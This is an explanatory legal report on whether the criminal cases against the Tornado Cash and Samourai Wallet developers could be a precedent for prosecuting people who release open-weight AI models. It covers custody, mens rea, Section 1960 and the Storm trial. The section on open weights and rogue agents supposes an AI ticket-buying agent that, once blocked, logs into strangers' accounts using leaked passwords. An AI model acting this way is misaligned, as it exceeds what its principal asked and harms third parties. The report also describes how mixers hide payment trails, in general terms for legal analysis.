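# Criminal prosecution of privacy-tool developers as a precedent for charging people who release open-weight AI models

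## What is being compared, and what does a criminal conviction require?

Cryptocurrency privacy tools make it hard to trace who paid whom. In August 2025 a federal jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of the privacy tool Tornado Cash, of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. A week earlier, according to CryptoPotato's *Roman Storm Convicted in Tornado Cash Case*, the two founders of Samourai Wallet, a similar tool for Bitcoin, had pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy charge. All three men had written and published software that other people used to move criminal money.

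Companies and researchers who publish the trained parameters of AI models are in an outwardly similar position. Anyone can download such a model, and someone may use it to build a system that commits fraud or breaks into computers. It is an open question whether prosecutors could charge the publisher on the same reasoning.

At a hearing in April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who presided over Storm's trial, asked the prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no. When she asked about maintaining it, the prosecutor suggested that this could be a crime, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Failla warned both sides not to read too much into her questions. Still, a legal line between creating a tool and maintaining it would matter a good deal to people who publish a model and then have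 nothing further to do with the copies.

### Mixers and custody

Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, the blockchain. The ledger lists addresses rather than names, but an investigator or a business rival can often tie an address to a person. Foley & Lardner, a US law firm, mentions IP addresses and data from cryptocurrency exchanges as two ways to do this. Anyone who makes the connection can then see every payment that person has sent or received at that address.

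A mixer pools cryptocurrency from many users and pays it out to new addresses, so that an observer cannot easily match a deposit to a withdrawal. In the design that Foley & Lardner describes, an algorithm also varies the amounts and timing of the payouts, because an observer could link a deposit of 3.7 coins at noon to a withdrawal of 3.7 coins at 12:05.

People have lawful reasons to want this service. A US Treasury report to Congress of March 2026 accepted that users may wish to conceal their personal wealth, business payments, charitable donations or spending habits, according to Digital Watch's *Crypto mixers gain recognition in US Treasury assessment*. Foley & Lardner gives the further example of donors who conceal transfers of money to Ukrainians under siege. Thieves want the same service because the ledger otherwise shows the path of every stolen coin. North Korea stole at least $2.8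 billion in digital assets between January 2024 and September 2025, including $1.5 billion in a single theft, according to the US Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026).

Officials have struggled to define mixing in a way that covers thieves but not donors. In October 2023 FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the anti-money-laundering rules, proposed that banks report transactions involving mixing. The proposed definition covered any way of facilitating transactions that obscures their source, destination or amount, and its examples included single-use wallets and delays chosen by users. Coin Center, an advocacy group, objected that ordinary users protect their privacy with these techniques. FinCEN (2026) announced on 5 October that it was withdrawing the proposal. The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026)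 reports that the notice cited commenters' worry about "a chilling effect on legitimate activity", though FinCEN still holds that criminals use mixers to hinder investigations. The proposal had never taken effect, so its withdrawal does not change banks' duties.

Custody depends on who holds the private key, a secret number that authorises payments from an address. With a custodial mixer, users send their coins to an address whose key the operator holds, so the operator could steal the coins, freeze them, or demand a passport before paying out. The makers of a non-custodial tool never hold the keys needed to move users' money. Their software may help users assemble a joint transaction in which each signs for their own coins, or it may rely on a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone calls it. In this case, the contract accepts deposits and releases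 them to anyone who supplies the right cryptographic proof. Some smart contracts are immutable, so even their developers can no longer change them. Foley & Lardner describes Tornado Cash as a tool of this sort.

US law has begun to reflect the difference. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 statute on stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency), excludes people who develop self-custodial software interfaces from its definition of "digital asset service provider". Treasury's March 2026 report recommended no new restrictions on non-custodial mixers, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule*. But neither the stablecoin definition by itself nor a recommendation to Congress narrows a crime that Congress defined in another statute.

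### Open weights and rogue agents

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large files of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. The releaser is the person or company that publishes the weights, whether they trained the model from scratch or modified someone else's.

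Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers who advise AI companies on criminal liability, distinguishes the creator of a model from the operator, a creator who also offers the model through its own interface. An operator can monitor what users do and keep some control over how the model behaves. Someone who releases a model's weights can do neither with copies that other people run. They can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. If they delete the original file from the hosting site, existing copies will still work. People with those copies can also train the model further, and may remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

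An agent is a model joined to a program that carries out the model's instructions. The program gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation. The model returns a next step, such as a web search, a command or a payment. The program executes that step and reports the result to the model, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. A person sets the goal but may not supervise the steps that follow.

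Suppose a ticket reseller tells an AI agent to buy as many concert seats as it can. The ticket site blocks the account after a few purchases. Two hundred steps later, the agent is logging in to strangers' accounts with passwords from a leaked database. The reseller never asked for that, and the person who released the agent's underlying model has never heard of the reseller. This is a small example of a rogue AI agent, a system that takes harmful actions over many steps without any person directing them.

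Just Security's guide explains why such behaviour is hard to foresee. A model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions and may show abilities its creators did not expect. Interaction with other changing systems can make both problems worse. Criminal law has usually focused on the person operating a technology when it causes harm. Here, the operator may have given an innocent instruction, and the person who released the model gave none.

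### Act and state of mind

A conviction ordinarily requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Someone who walks out of a café with another customer's umbrella has not committed theft if she honestly believed it was hers, because she lacked the culpable state of mind. Strict-liability offences, which require only the act, are rare.

States of mind run from the careless to the deliberate, and each crime specifies how far up the ladder the prosecution must climb. The same act can sit on any rung:

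| State of mind | What it means | A roofer throws old tiles into the street |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to notice a serious risk that a careful person would have noticed | He never checks whether anyone is below, and a tile hits a passer-by |
| Recklessness | Seeing a serious, unjustified risk and taking it anyway | He sees people walking past and throws, hoping to miss them |
| Knowledge | Being aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain of the result | The street is so crowded that a tile must hit someone; he throws because he wants to finish early |
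| Purpose | Wanting the result | He aims at a man who owes him money |

Most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant knew the relevant facts, and ignorance of the law is usually no defence. Some regulatory crimes, including export offences, also require that the defendant acted wilfully, knowing that the conduct was unlawful. For example, a traveller who knowingly packs a night-vision scope acts wilfully only if he also knows that he may not take it abroad.

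Recklessness can support even a murder conviction, as Just Security's guide shows with a California case, *People v. Knoller* (2007). Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs with a record of about thirty threatening incidents, ignored advice to muzzle them, and walked them through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The state's supreme court held that malice required only awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Knoller had been warned repeatedly about two particular animals under her own control, which is very different from being generally aware that a mass-produced product can hurt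 people.

Courts treat wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a strong suspicion, as knowledge. For example, a courier might accept ten times the normal fee to drive a sealed van across a border, think it highly probable that the van holds drugs, and take care never to look. A courier who was merely incurious and had no strong suspicion is only careless, which does not count as knowledge.

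### Liability for other people's crimes

Storm's conviction and the Samourai pleas were all for conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. If two clerks agree to empty the office safe on Friday and one of them copies the key, they are guilty of conspiracy even if the police arrest them on Thursday, before they take any money. The prosecution must show that each defendant knowingly joined the agreement and intended the crime to take place.

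A person aids and abets a crime by deliberately helping someone else commit it, with the intent that the crime succeed. The two need not have an agreement. A woman who lends her brother a ladder so that he can climb through a neighbour's window has aided a burglary, but the shop that sold her the ladder has not, even if the cashier had doubts about her. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), quoted in Just Security's guide, the Supreme Court required "an affirmative act in furtherance of that offense" together with "the intent of facilitating the offense's commission".

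Under the guide's interpretation, a person who commits a crime directly can often be convicted for acting knowingly, but a person who helps must have intended to help. Few defendants announce their intent, so prosecutors may prove it with circumstantial evidence such as private messages, business plans and how the defendant treated a product's worst customers. Much of the argument about software developers is over how far a jury may infer intent from knowledge.

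### Section 1960

The crime in both privacy-tool cases comes from 18 U.S.C. § 1960. It punishes anyone who knowingly runs, controls or owns an unlicensed money transmitting business, or part of one, with up to five years in prison. Subsection (b)(1) gives three alternative ways in which a money transmitting business can count as "unlicensed", and the prosecution needs only one:

- **(A)** The business operates without a state licence where state law makes that a crime, whether or not the defendant knew that it needed one.
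- **(B)** The business fails to comply with the federal registration rules for money transmitters, which FinCEN administers.
- **(C)** The business moves money that the defendant knows came from a crime, or money that is meant "to promote or support unlawful activity".

A corner shop that wires cash abroad could fall under any of the three. It might lack the state licence, or hold the licence but never register with FinCEN. Under (C), the provision on which Storm went to trial, the shop would be "unlicensed" even with every document in order if it sent a customer's money knowing that it came from burglaries.

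The section defines money transmitting broadly, to include transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means, and does not use the word "custody". According to CryptoPotato, Coin Center argues that Storm's conviction rests on a contested reading of "money transmission" and disregards FinCEN's guidance that developers without control of users' funds are not transmitters. If Coin Center is right, what Storm knew about his users matters much less, because he was not running a money transmitting business.

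Publishing a model does not transmit anyone's funds, so Section 1960 would almost never apply to someone who releases one. Prosecutors might still reuse the reasoning they built on Section 1960(b)(1)(C), that someone who keeps a general-purpose tool running while knowing that criminals use it has taken part in their crimes, but they would have to apply it under a different criminal statute.

### What "precedent" can mean

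In the strict legal sense, a binding precedent is a ruling of law by a higher court that the courts below it must follow. In November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts were not "property" that the Treasury could block under sanctions law. That ruling binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi on that point, but a judge in New York may either find it persuasive or disregard it. Even a binding ruling covers only the issues the court decided. For example, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog, its opinion dealt with venue and the reliability of forensic evidence, according to Keely (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Rulings on those issues do not settle what a developer who runs no service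 may publish.

A trial judge's ruling on a point of law does not bind other judges, though a well-argued one can influence many of them. The same is true of any decision by Failla on Storm's request for acquittal.

A jury verdict carries less legal weight still. Jurors apply the judge's instructions to one defendant's conduct and give no reasons, and another jury may decide differently on similar facts. A guilty plea settles even less for other people, because the defendant gives up the chance to contest the government's reading of the law, often in return for a lighter charge. Developers can learn from prosecutorial policy whom the Justice Department currently means to charge, but a later attorney general can withdraw that policy.

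The 2025 outcomes were mostly of these weaker kinds: one partial verdict, two guilty pleas and a set of policy statements. None of them requires a court to convict or acquit the next developer.

They can still change behaviour. A developer deciding whether to publish will consider arrest, legal fees and years of waiting as well as the chance of winning on appeal. Foley & Lardner wrote that the verdict gave the industry no clear guidance, and in the same article advised developers and operators of decentralised protocols to consult counsel about compliance programmes and other safeguards.

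## What did Roman Storm build, and what was he convicted of?

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev released Tornado Cash on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. Part of the system ran on its own, but the founders kept working on the rest for three years. The criminal case is mostly about that work.

### From deposit to withdrawal

Suppose Alice has 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, at an address her former employer can identify as hers. She wants to spend it without the employer watching.

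Tornado Cash had separate pools for fixed amounts, including 1, 10 and 100 ether. Alice chooses the 10-ether pool. Software on her computer picks two long random numbers and saves them as a secret note. It then scrambles the numbers into a fingerprint, which anyone with the note can compute but nobody can turn back into the note. Alice sends her 10 ether and the fingerprint to the pool's smart contract, which adds the fingerprint to a public list. Every deposit in the pool is the same size, so the amount doesn't help identify who made it.

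Some weeks later, Alice wants to withdraw her money. Her software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, the proof shows that Alice knows the two numbers behind one of the fingerprints on the list. The contract can check the proof, but nobody watching can tell which fingerprint is hers. If the list holds 500 deposits, any of them could be Alice's.

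When she withdraws, she must also publish a second fingerprint, made from only one of her two numbers, so that she cannot reuse the same note until the pool is empty. If the note is the pair (*n*, *s*) and *H* is the scrambling function, the deposit publishes *H*(*n*, *s*) and the withdrawal publishes *H*(*n*). The contract rejects any *H*(*n*) that has already been used. An observer without the note cannot match the second fingerprint to the first.

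The contract then pays 10 ether to whatever address Alice names, normally a new one. But every Ethereum transaction costs a fee in ether, and a new address has none. If Alice sent it ether from her old address, she would link the two again. She can instead use a relayer, an independent operator who submits the withdrawal for her, pays the network fee and keeps a small part of the 10 ether. The proof fixes the destination and the relayer's fee, so the relayer cannot redirect the money.

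The founders never see Alice's note. If she loses it, neither Storm nor anyone else can get her ether back.

### What the founders could still change

A skilled user could send instructions to the contracts directly, but most people used the Tornado Cash website, which created the note, built the proof and offered a choice of relayers. The founders also issued a token called TORN, whose holders could vote on changes to the system. After an upgrade in early 2022, relayers had to lock up some TORN to be listed on the website.

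| Part | What it did | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Held deposits, checked proofs and paid withdrawals | Nobody, after the founders gave up their power over the main pools in 2020 |
| Website | Created notes and proofs, and connected users with relayers | The founders, though old copies stayed online |
| Relay system | Carried transactions between users, relayers and pools | TORN holders, by voting for upgrades that developers wrote |
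| TORN | Gave its holders votes, and had a market price | TORN holders, who included the founders |

According to *US v. Storm* (2025), a timeline by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group on Storm's side, prosecutors claimed in the indictment that the founders operated a business on the grounds that they hosted the website, held TORN and maintained the algorithm for relayers. *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025), by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that prosecutors may for this reason see the founders differently from developers who are less involved with their software after launch. This was Steptoe's guess, since prosecutors had set out no such rule.

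### The three charges

Prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Storm and Semenov on 23 August 2023, and Storm was arrested near Seattle the same day. Semenov is still at large. Dutch police had arrested Pertsev a year earlier, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in 2024. The maximum sentences below come from *Tornado Cash dev Storm guilty of money transmission*, DL News' account of Storm's trial.

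| Count | Alleged conspiracy | Maximum sentence | Result in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | To commit money laundering | 20 years | No verdict |
| Two | To operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | 5 years | Guilty |
| Three | To violate US sanctions | 20 years | No verdict |

In each count, prosecutors alleged an agreement between the founders. They did not claim that Storm had made a deal with a hacker. On this theory, the founders could be guilty of conspiring to launder money if they agreed to keep providing a service that they knew thieves were using to hide stolen coins.

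Count Three relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The Treasury had sanctioned the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, in 2019, so Americans could not lawfully deal in its property. Prosecutors said the founders had conspired to violate those sanctions by moving the group's stolen cryptocurrency.

Prosecutors originally based Count Two on two theories under Section 1960, that the founders had failed to register with FinCEN (subsection (b)(1)(B)) and that they had transmitted money they knew to be criminal (subsection (b)(1)(C)). On 15 May 2025, after a new Justice Department memo on cryptocurrency cases, prosecutors dropped the registration theory and kept the second.

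In March 2024, Storm had asked Judge Failla to dismiss all three counts, and she refused that September. DL News reports that she found Tornado Cash "not meaningfully different" from mixers that earlier courts had treated as money transmitting businesses, although its makers never held the keys to users' money. She also held that the laundering charge did not require Storm to control the protocol or take part in the underlying thefts. His lawyers said the government was prosecuting him for writing code. Failla replied that this overstated the indictment, and that jurors who accepted his account would acquit him.

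### The sanctions case and why it did not help Storm

While Storm waited for trial, Tornado Cash users won a separate case against the Treasury. In August 2022 the department's sanctions office, OFAC, had put Tornado Cash on its blocking list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the mixer. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Six users sued, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase funded their case.

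In their case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its power by sanctioning the immutable pool contracts. The sanctions statute allows the government to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court reasoned that property must be something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody could keep others from using these contracts. Their developers could not switch them off, and anyone with an internet connection could still use them after OFAC had listed them.

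OFAC removed the Tornado Cash website and contracts from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, saying it did so at its own discretion. The DeFi Education Fund took this wording to imply that OFAC might list them again. On 28 April, a federal court in Texas permanently barred OFAC from enforcing the sanctions against the contracts. Semenov stayed on the list.

Storm's lawyers asked Failla to reconsider her refusal to dismiss the charges, but she declined. She said that the Fifth Circuit had ruled on the immutable contracts, while Storm's alleged crimes involved other parts of the protocol. A person can run a business around such contracts even if nobody owns them.

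The delisting did not end the charges either. Count Three concerned the property of the Lazarus Group, which was under sanctions before OFAC listed Tornado Cash and remained so after the delisting. Counts One and Two did not depend on sanctions, because stolen money remains stolen even when it passes through a contract that the Treasury cannot block.

### The evidence at trial

The trial opened in Manhattan on 14 July 2025. According to Mayer Brown, both sides agreed that Storm had laundered no money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people were using it lawfully. The two sides disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the criminals' business.

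The best evidence of what Storm knew came from the March 2022 theft of about $600 million from the Ronin bridge, software that moves cryptocurrency between two blockchains. The FBI publicly attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group. DL News reports that the hackers put some $500 million of the money through Tornado Cash. Storm wrote to his colleagues, "Guys, we are f***ing done for," according to Venable's *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment*. In announcing the verdict, prosecutors stressed that Storm kept transmitting the stolen funds after the FBI had named the thieves (IRS, *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted of knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds*, 2025).

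Ronin was the largest of many cases. According to Venable, an FBI tracing expert testified that the proceeds of 16 major hacks and scams made up about half of Tornado Cash's volume from 2020 to 2022. The defence said most of the money had no connection to crime, and it called users to explain why they had wanted privacy. Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia University, said he did not want the public to know where his investments were. Prosecutor Benjamin Gianforti asked jurors, "Isn't anonymity just another word for concealment?"

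Andre Llacuna, who had helped run a $1.1 million scam involving digital collectibles, testified for the government that Tornado Cash had seemed the best way to hide the money. This was good evidence of why criminals liked the tool, but little evidence of what Storm intended. Hanfeng Lin, who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to an online fraud, told jurors that some of her money had gone through Tornado Cash. The defence could find no such connection and threatened to seek a mistrial. An IRS agent then testified that he had traced her money to Tornado Cash, using a method the defence called dubious.

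#### Control and screening

Prosecutors used private messages from Pertsev's phone to counter the argument that Storm could not have stopped any of this. In February 2022, while the founders were discussing an upgrade to the relay system, Semenov said in a voice message that the protocol "seems immutable, but everyone must use the proxy". The proxy is a contract that passes users' instructions on to the pools. Semenov added that the founders had, in a way, taken back power. Storm replied that other supposedly decentralised projects had similar central points, and that this was no reason to hold back correct updates.

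Philip Werlau, an investigator at the blockchain analytics firm AnChain.AI, testified that the founders could have changed the relay system's code to deter laundering, and that about 99% of deposits relied on that system. His evidence made the immutability of the pools much less useful to the defence, because founders who could not change the pools might still have been able to restrict the system that nearly everyone used to reach them.

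The founders blocked access from certain places and discussed ways to block certain users, according to Mayer Brown. After the Treasury identified the wallet that held most of the Ronin money, Tornado Cash blocked that wallet too. Thieves could avoid the block by moving the coins to another wallet first, and prosecutors said the founders knew this.

The defence's expert, the cryptographer Matt Edman, thought that stronger measures would have achieved little. Users could avoid any new restriction by opening an older version of the website, which remained available on a file-sharing network. At least one hacker seems to have done so. Edman's point would apply to anything an author publishes and cannot recall. It is a weaker answer to Werlau, since a measure can deter many people without stopping a determined thief.

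#### Profit and reputation

Prosecutors put the founders' profits at more than $12 million. They also showed jurors pictures of promotional T-shirts with washing machines on them. Defence lawyer David Patton called the shirts a joke, according to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash trial is now in the jury's hands*. Patton told the jury that Storm's money came from selling TORN, and that the token lost value when the press reported on criminals using the mixer. The developers charged users no fee and took no cut of the laundered money.

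If that is right, Storm had a financial reason to want the hackers gone. The government replied that large criminal deposits benefited the business. That argument has some technical support, because a pool hides its users better as it fills up. Stolen coins could therefore make the product more attractive even if nobody paid the founders a commission. This doesn't settle whether Storm wanted the stolen coins or merely tolerated them, and the laundering count may have depended on that difference.

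#### What the jury did not hear

DL News, citing The Rage, reports that just before trial Judge Failla barred both sides from mentioning free speech, FinCEN or the sanctions on Tornado Cash in front of jurors. Jurors therefore could not consider FinCEN's published view of when a software developer counts as a money transmitter, so their guilty verdict is not evidence that they would have rejected it.

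Two potential defence witnesses also did not testify. After prosecutors contacted them during the trial, both said they might invoke their right to remain silent. Prosecutors had said they were considering charges against executives at Dragonfly, a venture capital firm that invested $900,000 in Tornado Cash, but later backed away from this.

### Did the jury have to find that Storm knew?

On 6 August 2025, after about four days of deliberation, the jury found Storm guilty on Count Two but could not agree on Counts One and Three. The government may try him again on those two counts because a deadlock is not an acquittal.

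Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of what the guilty verdict means. The law firm Venable wrote that Count Two required only that Storm knowingly and intentionally failed to get a licence. Another firm, Ballard Spahr, wrote on its blog Money Laundering Watch that the jury did not have to find any ties between Storm and illicit funds, and described the conviction as punishment for his decision not to register. On these accounts, the verdict is only about licensing and registration, so it would have almost no bearing on people who publish other kinds of software.

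Both accounts describe the theory that prosecutors had dropped. The indictment charged Count Two under (b)(1)(B) and (b)(1)(C), but prosecutors withdrew (b)(1)(B), the registration provision, in their letter of 15 May. Steptoe reports that only (b)(1)(C), which concerns funds with a criminal origin or purpose, was left for trial. Venable's own article mentions that prosecutors then concentrated on funds that Storm knew to be criminal. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) confirms that the conviction was under (b)(1)(C), though the group had every reason to present it as a licensing technicality if it could.

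The government understood the verdict in the same way. Its announcement used the phrase "knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds" in the headline and said that Storm personally knew of many instances in which criminals had used Tornado Cash.

Count Two therefore did depend on Storm knowing that the money came from crime. Ballard Spahr is right in the narrower sense that the jury did not have to find that he had met, advised or made a deal with any hacker. The jury only had to find that he agreed with his co-founders to run a money transmitting business that moved funds he knew came from crime.

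How much Storm had to know to be convicted is less clear. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) gave jurors only a choice of guilty or not guilty on each count, so they did not record which thefts they thought Storm knew about or when he learned of them. For the Ronin theft, they had a named thief and a message from Storm about the theft. A developer who knows only that some unidentified users are probably criminals would be in a different position, and this jury did not have to decide such a case.

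The deadlocked counts are harder to interpret. Money laundering requires both knowing that the funds are dirty and a transaction designed to hide their origin or serve some other forbidden purpose. Venable thinks the difficulty of proving intent probably explains the split. On the sanctions count, jurors asked during deliberations whether the sanctions covered the intermediary wallets that hackers used to reach Tornado Cash, and the answer was essentially no. Tornado Cash had blocked the listed wallet itself, so some jurors may have seen little basis to convict.

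### The unfinished case

Prosecutors asked Failla to jail Storm immediately, calling him a flight risk. She refused and left him free on a $2 million bond, partly because she thought he had a conviction worth fighting. She said the stability of the verdict was "very much in play" and that the Section 1960 count was perhaps the most interesting legally.

Storm filed a Rule 29 motion on 30 September 2025, asking Failla to acquit him on all three counts. Such motions are hard to win, because the judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted on it. According to the DeFi Education Fund, Storm's lawyers argued that failing to stop a wrong is not the same as agreeing to help with it. They said the government had proved only that he kept improving a lawful product after he learned who else was using it.

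At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Failla pressed prosecutor Ben Arad on whether creating or maintaining Tornado Cash was a crime, and the two sides argued at length about intent. Prosecutors said that Storm's work had helped the launderers and earned him money. One of them caused a stir by implying that people whose own funds had mixed with criminal funds in Tornado Cash might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. That aside suggests how far the government's reasoning might extend if a court put no limit on it, though it is not a charging policy.

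The other main dispute was over venue. The government must try a defendant in a district where the crime took place, and for a conspiracy that includes any district where a member did something to advance it. Storm lived in Washington state, and the software ran on computers around the world. To justify trying him in New York, prosecutors pointed to investors, a hacker and a lawyer for a hacked exchange who were all there, and to the founders' payments to a cloud service that used a Manhattan bank. The defence answered that the investment was irrelevant and that paying for cloud services did not further a criminal conspiracy.

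In 2024, a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog, of money laundering and unlicensed money transmission. The appeals court upheld the conviction and found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to the district, Keely reports. A filing in Storm's case in October 2026 cites that ruling on venue. The ruling may help prosecutors show that an online mixer can have a sufficient link to a city where its operator does not live. It does not bind Failla, though, and it does not help settle whether the author of a non-custodial tool transmits money, because Sterlingov's service took custody of its users' coins.

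If Storm won on venue alone, the decision would leave the larger questions unanswered. Prosecutors could also bring the case again elsewhere, because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that the government may retry a defendant after a trial in the wrong place.

A finding that the evidence was too weak would have more lasting effects. On Count Two, the government could appeal and ask a higher court to restore the jury's verdict. The two deadlocked counts have no verdict to restore, so an acquittal by the judge would end them permanently under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977).

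On 9 March 2026, while the motion was still pending, prosecutors told Failla that they intended to retry Storm on Counts One and Three, and asked for a three-week trial starting on 5 or 12 October. The defence called it premature to set a date before the ruling. The retrial has since moved to 26 April 2027. Storm also awaits sentencing on Count Two, for which he faces prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

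Failla had not ruled on the motion as of late 2026. If she lets the conviction stand, Storm can appeal to the Second Circuit after sentencing. That court's reading of Section 1960 would bind federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

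## Why did the Samourai Wallet developers plead guilty if they never held users' money?

When Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025, each faced up to 25 years in prison if convicted at trial, but at most five under the plea. Prosecutors also had messages in which both men invited criminals to use Samourai Wallet. The two did have a respectable argument that they were not money transmitters, because they never held their users' keys. FinCEN staff had privately told prosecutors that this probably put Samourai Wallet outside the registration rules.

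### Whirlpool and Ricochet

Samourai was a phone app for holding and sending bitcoin. Rodriguez, its chief executive, and Hill, its chief technology officer, began developing it in about 2015, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times. The U.S. Department of Justice accepted in its indictment, *United States of America v. Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill*, that users' private keys stayed on their own phones. But the founders ran the servers that the app's two privacy features needed, and they charged fees for both features.

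They launched the mixer, Whirlpool, in 2019. Suppose Ben has 1 bitcoin and chooses the pool for pieces of 0.05 bitcoin. His app splits the coin into 19 pieces, each at a new address he controls. The same transaction pays Samourai a flat fee (0.00175 bitcoin for this pool in early 2024) and returns the change to Ben. For each piece, Samourai's coordinating server then picks four others at random from the pool and notifies the phones involved. The phones build a joint transaction that takes in the five pieces and sends out five at new addresses. The key to each new address is on its owner's phone.

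Anyone reading the ledger sees five equal amounts enter and five equal amounts leave, and has a one-in-five chance of guessing which output is Ben's. The server keeps entering his pieces in further rounds for free until he takes them out. If each of the five outputs goes through one more round in a separate transaction, Ben's piece could be any of 25 outputs.

Rodriguez used to compare Whirlpool to a smelter that melts down scratched gold bars and recasts them as clean ones. In Reason's *Keonne Rodriguez on Bitcoin, Privacy, and Going to Prison* (2026), an interview he gave two days before he was due in prison, he said the comparison was inexact because users never sent their bitcoin to a smelter and only moved it between addresses they controlled.

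Ricochet, introduced in 2017, was for people worried about blacklists. Cryptocurrency exchanges keep lists of addresses connected with crime or sanctions, and may block payments from them. Ricochet sent a payment through several unnecessary addresses, or hops, before it reached its destination. The keys again stayed on the user's phone, where the app created the chain of transactions, and a Samourai server broadcast them to the Bitcoin network.

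More than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $2 billion at the time, passed through the two features. The founders left most of their fees in Whirlpool, where those coins helped to mix other people's coins.

The founders had more control over Whirlpool than Storm had over Tornado Cash, because every Whirlpool round depended on their server, while nobody could switch off Tornado Cash's pools. According to L33tz's *US Government Seeks Maximum Sentence For Keonne Rodriguez And William Hill*, prosecutors also said that the seized servers held enough information to undo the mixing for some users. Hill replied that this affected only the roughly 20% of users whose wallets relied on Samourai's servers to calculate their balances. Those users had given the company a key that reveals a wallet's addresses but cannot be used to spend from them. The founders could therefore see where some people's coins went,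 though they could not move or freeze them.

### Can someone transmit money without controlling it?

Prosecutors alleged that Samourai "transferred funds on behalf of the public", and Section 1960's broad definition arguably covers the service its customers paid for. Customers paid Samourai a fee to have coins moved to a new address without a trace, and its servers found the mixing partners or broadcast the payments. On this reading, a firm can transfer money without holding it, much as a courier company that uses self-employed riders can deliver parcels without holding them.

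Rodriguez argued that users moved their own money, and that nobody can transmit something they do not have. Someone who seats five strangers at a table to swap banknotes has not paid or received any money. Prosecutors had some trouble with this point. They listed Samourai's "receipt and transmission" of funds that an undercover agent put into a Samourai wallet in October 2022 as an act that furthered the conspiracy, but by their own description of the app, the keys to that wallet were on the user's phone.

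FinCEN had given developers good reason to think as Rodriguez did. Its 2019 guidance treated custody or control of funds as a key factor in deciding whether a wallet provider was a money transmitter, according to three Perkins Coie lawyers in CfC St. Moritz's *Don't Believe the Hype*. They add that lawyers had historically understood money transmission to require custody or control. FinCEN also distinguished providers of anonymising software from providers of an anonymising service. Samourai's founders were arguably both, because they published an app and ran the servers behind it.

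Rodriguez told Reason that he and Hill launched Whirlpool after this guidance came out. He may be misremembering, because prosecutors dated the launch to about April 2019 and FinCEN published the guidance in May. But he also relied on guidance from 2013, and Hill told the court that he had studied FinCEN's guidance and designed the app to stay outside the definition. Both men said lawyers had advised them that their business was legal.

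The guidance was of limited help to the founders. FinCEN wrote it to explain the federal registration rules, so it bears most directly on the registration provision, (b)(1)(B). Prosecutors had also charged the founders under (b)(1)(C), which concerns criminal funds. Custody would still have mattered under (C), because (C) also applies only to a "money transmitting business". But a court would have had to decide what that phrase means, and it might have given FinCEN's view some weight or none.

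They also had a discouraging example in the same court, where Judge Failla had already rejected Storm's version of the custody argument. Their server arranged every mix, so they could hardly expect the argument to work better for them than it had for developers of immutable contracts.

### The call to FinCEN

On 23 August 2023, the day they unsealed the charges against Storm, Manhattan prosecutors spoke about Samourai to two FinCEN employees, including the head of its section on virtual assets and emerging technology, according to the defence letter in Bitcoin Magazine's *Defense In Samourai Case Argues That Hearing Over Delayed Brady Disclosure* (2025). The letter says both employees thought Samourai did not need to register, because it did not take custody of users' cryptocurrency.

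*FinCEN To SDNY* (L33tz, 2025) quotes slightly more careful wording from the prosecutors' disclosure: the fact that Samourai did not hold the keys "would strongly suggest that Samourai is not acting as an MSB", or money services business, the regulatory category that includes money transmitters. It also quotes an email in which prosecutors called the unlicensed-transmission charge "a difficult argument to make for us". Rodriguez later told Reason that FinCEN had given a flat no in writing, but the filings describe a somewhat hedged oral opinion.

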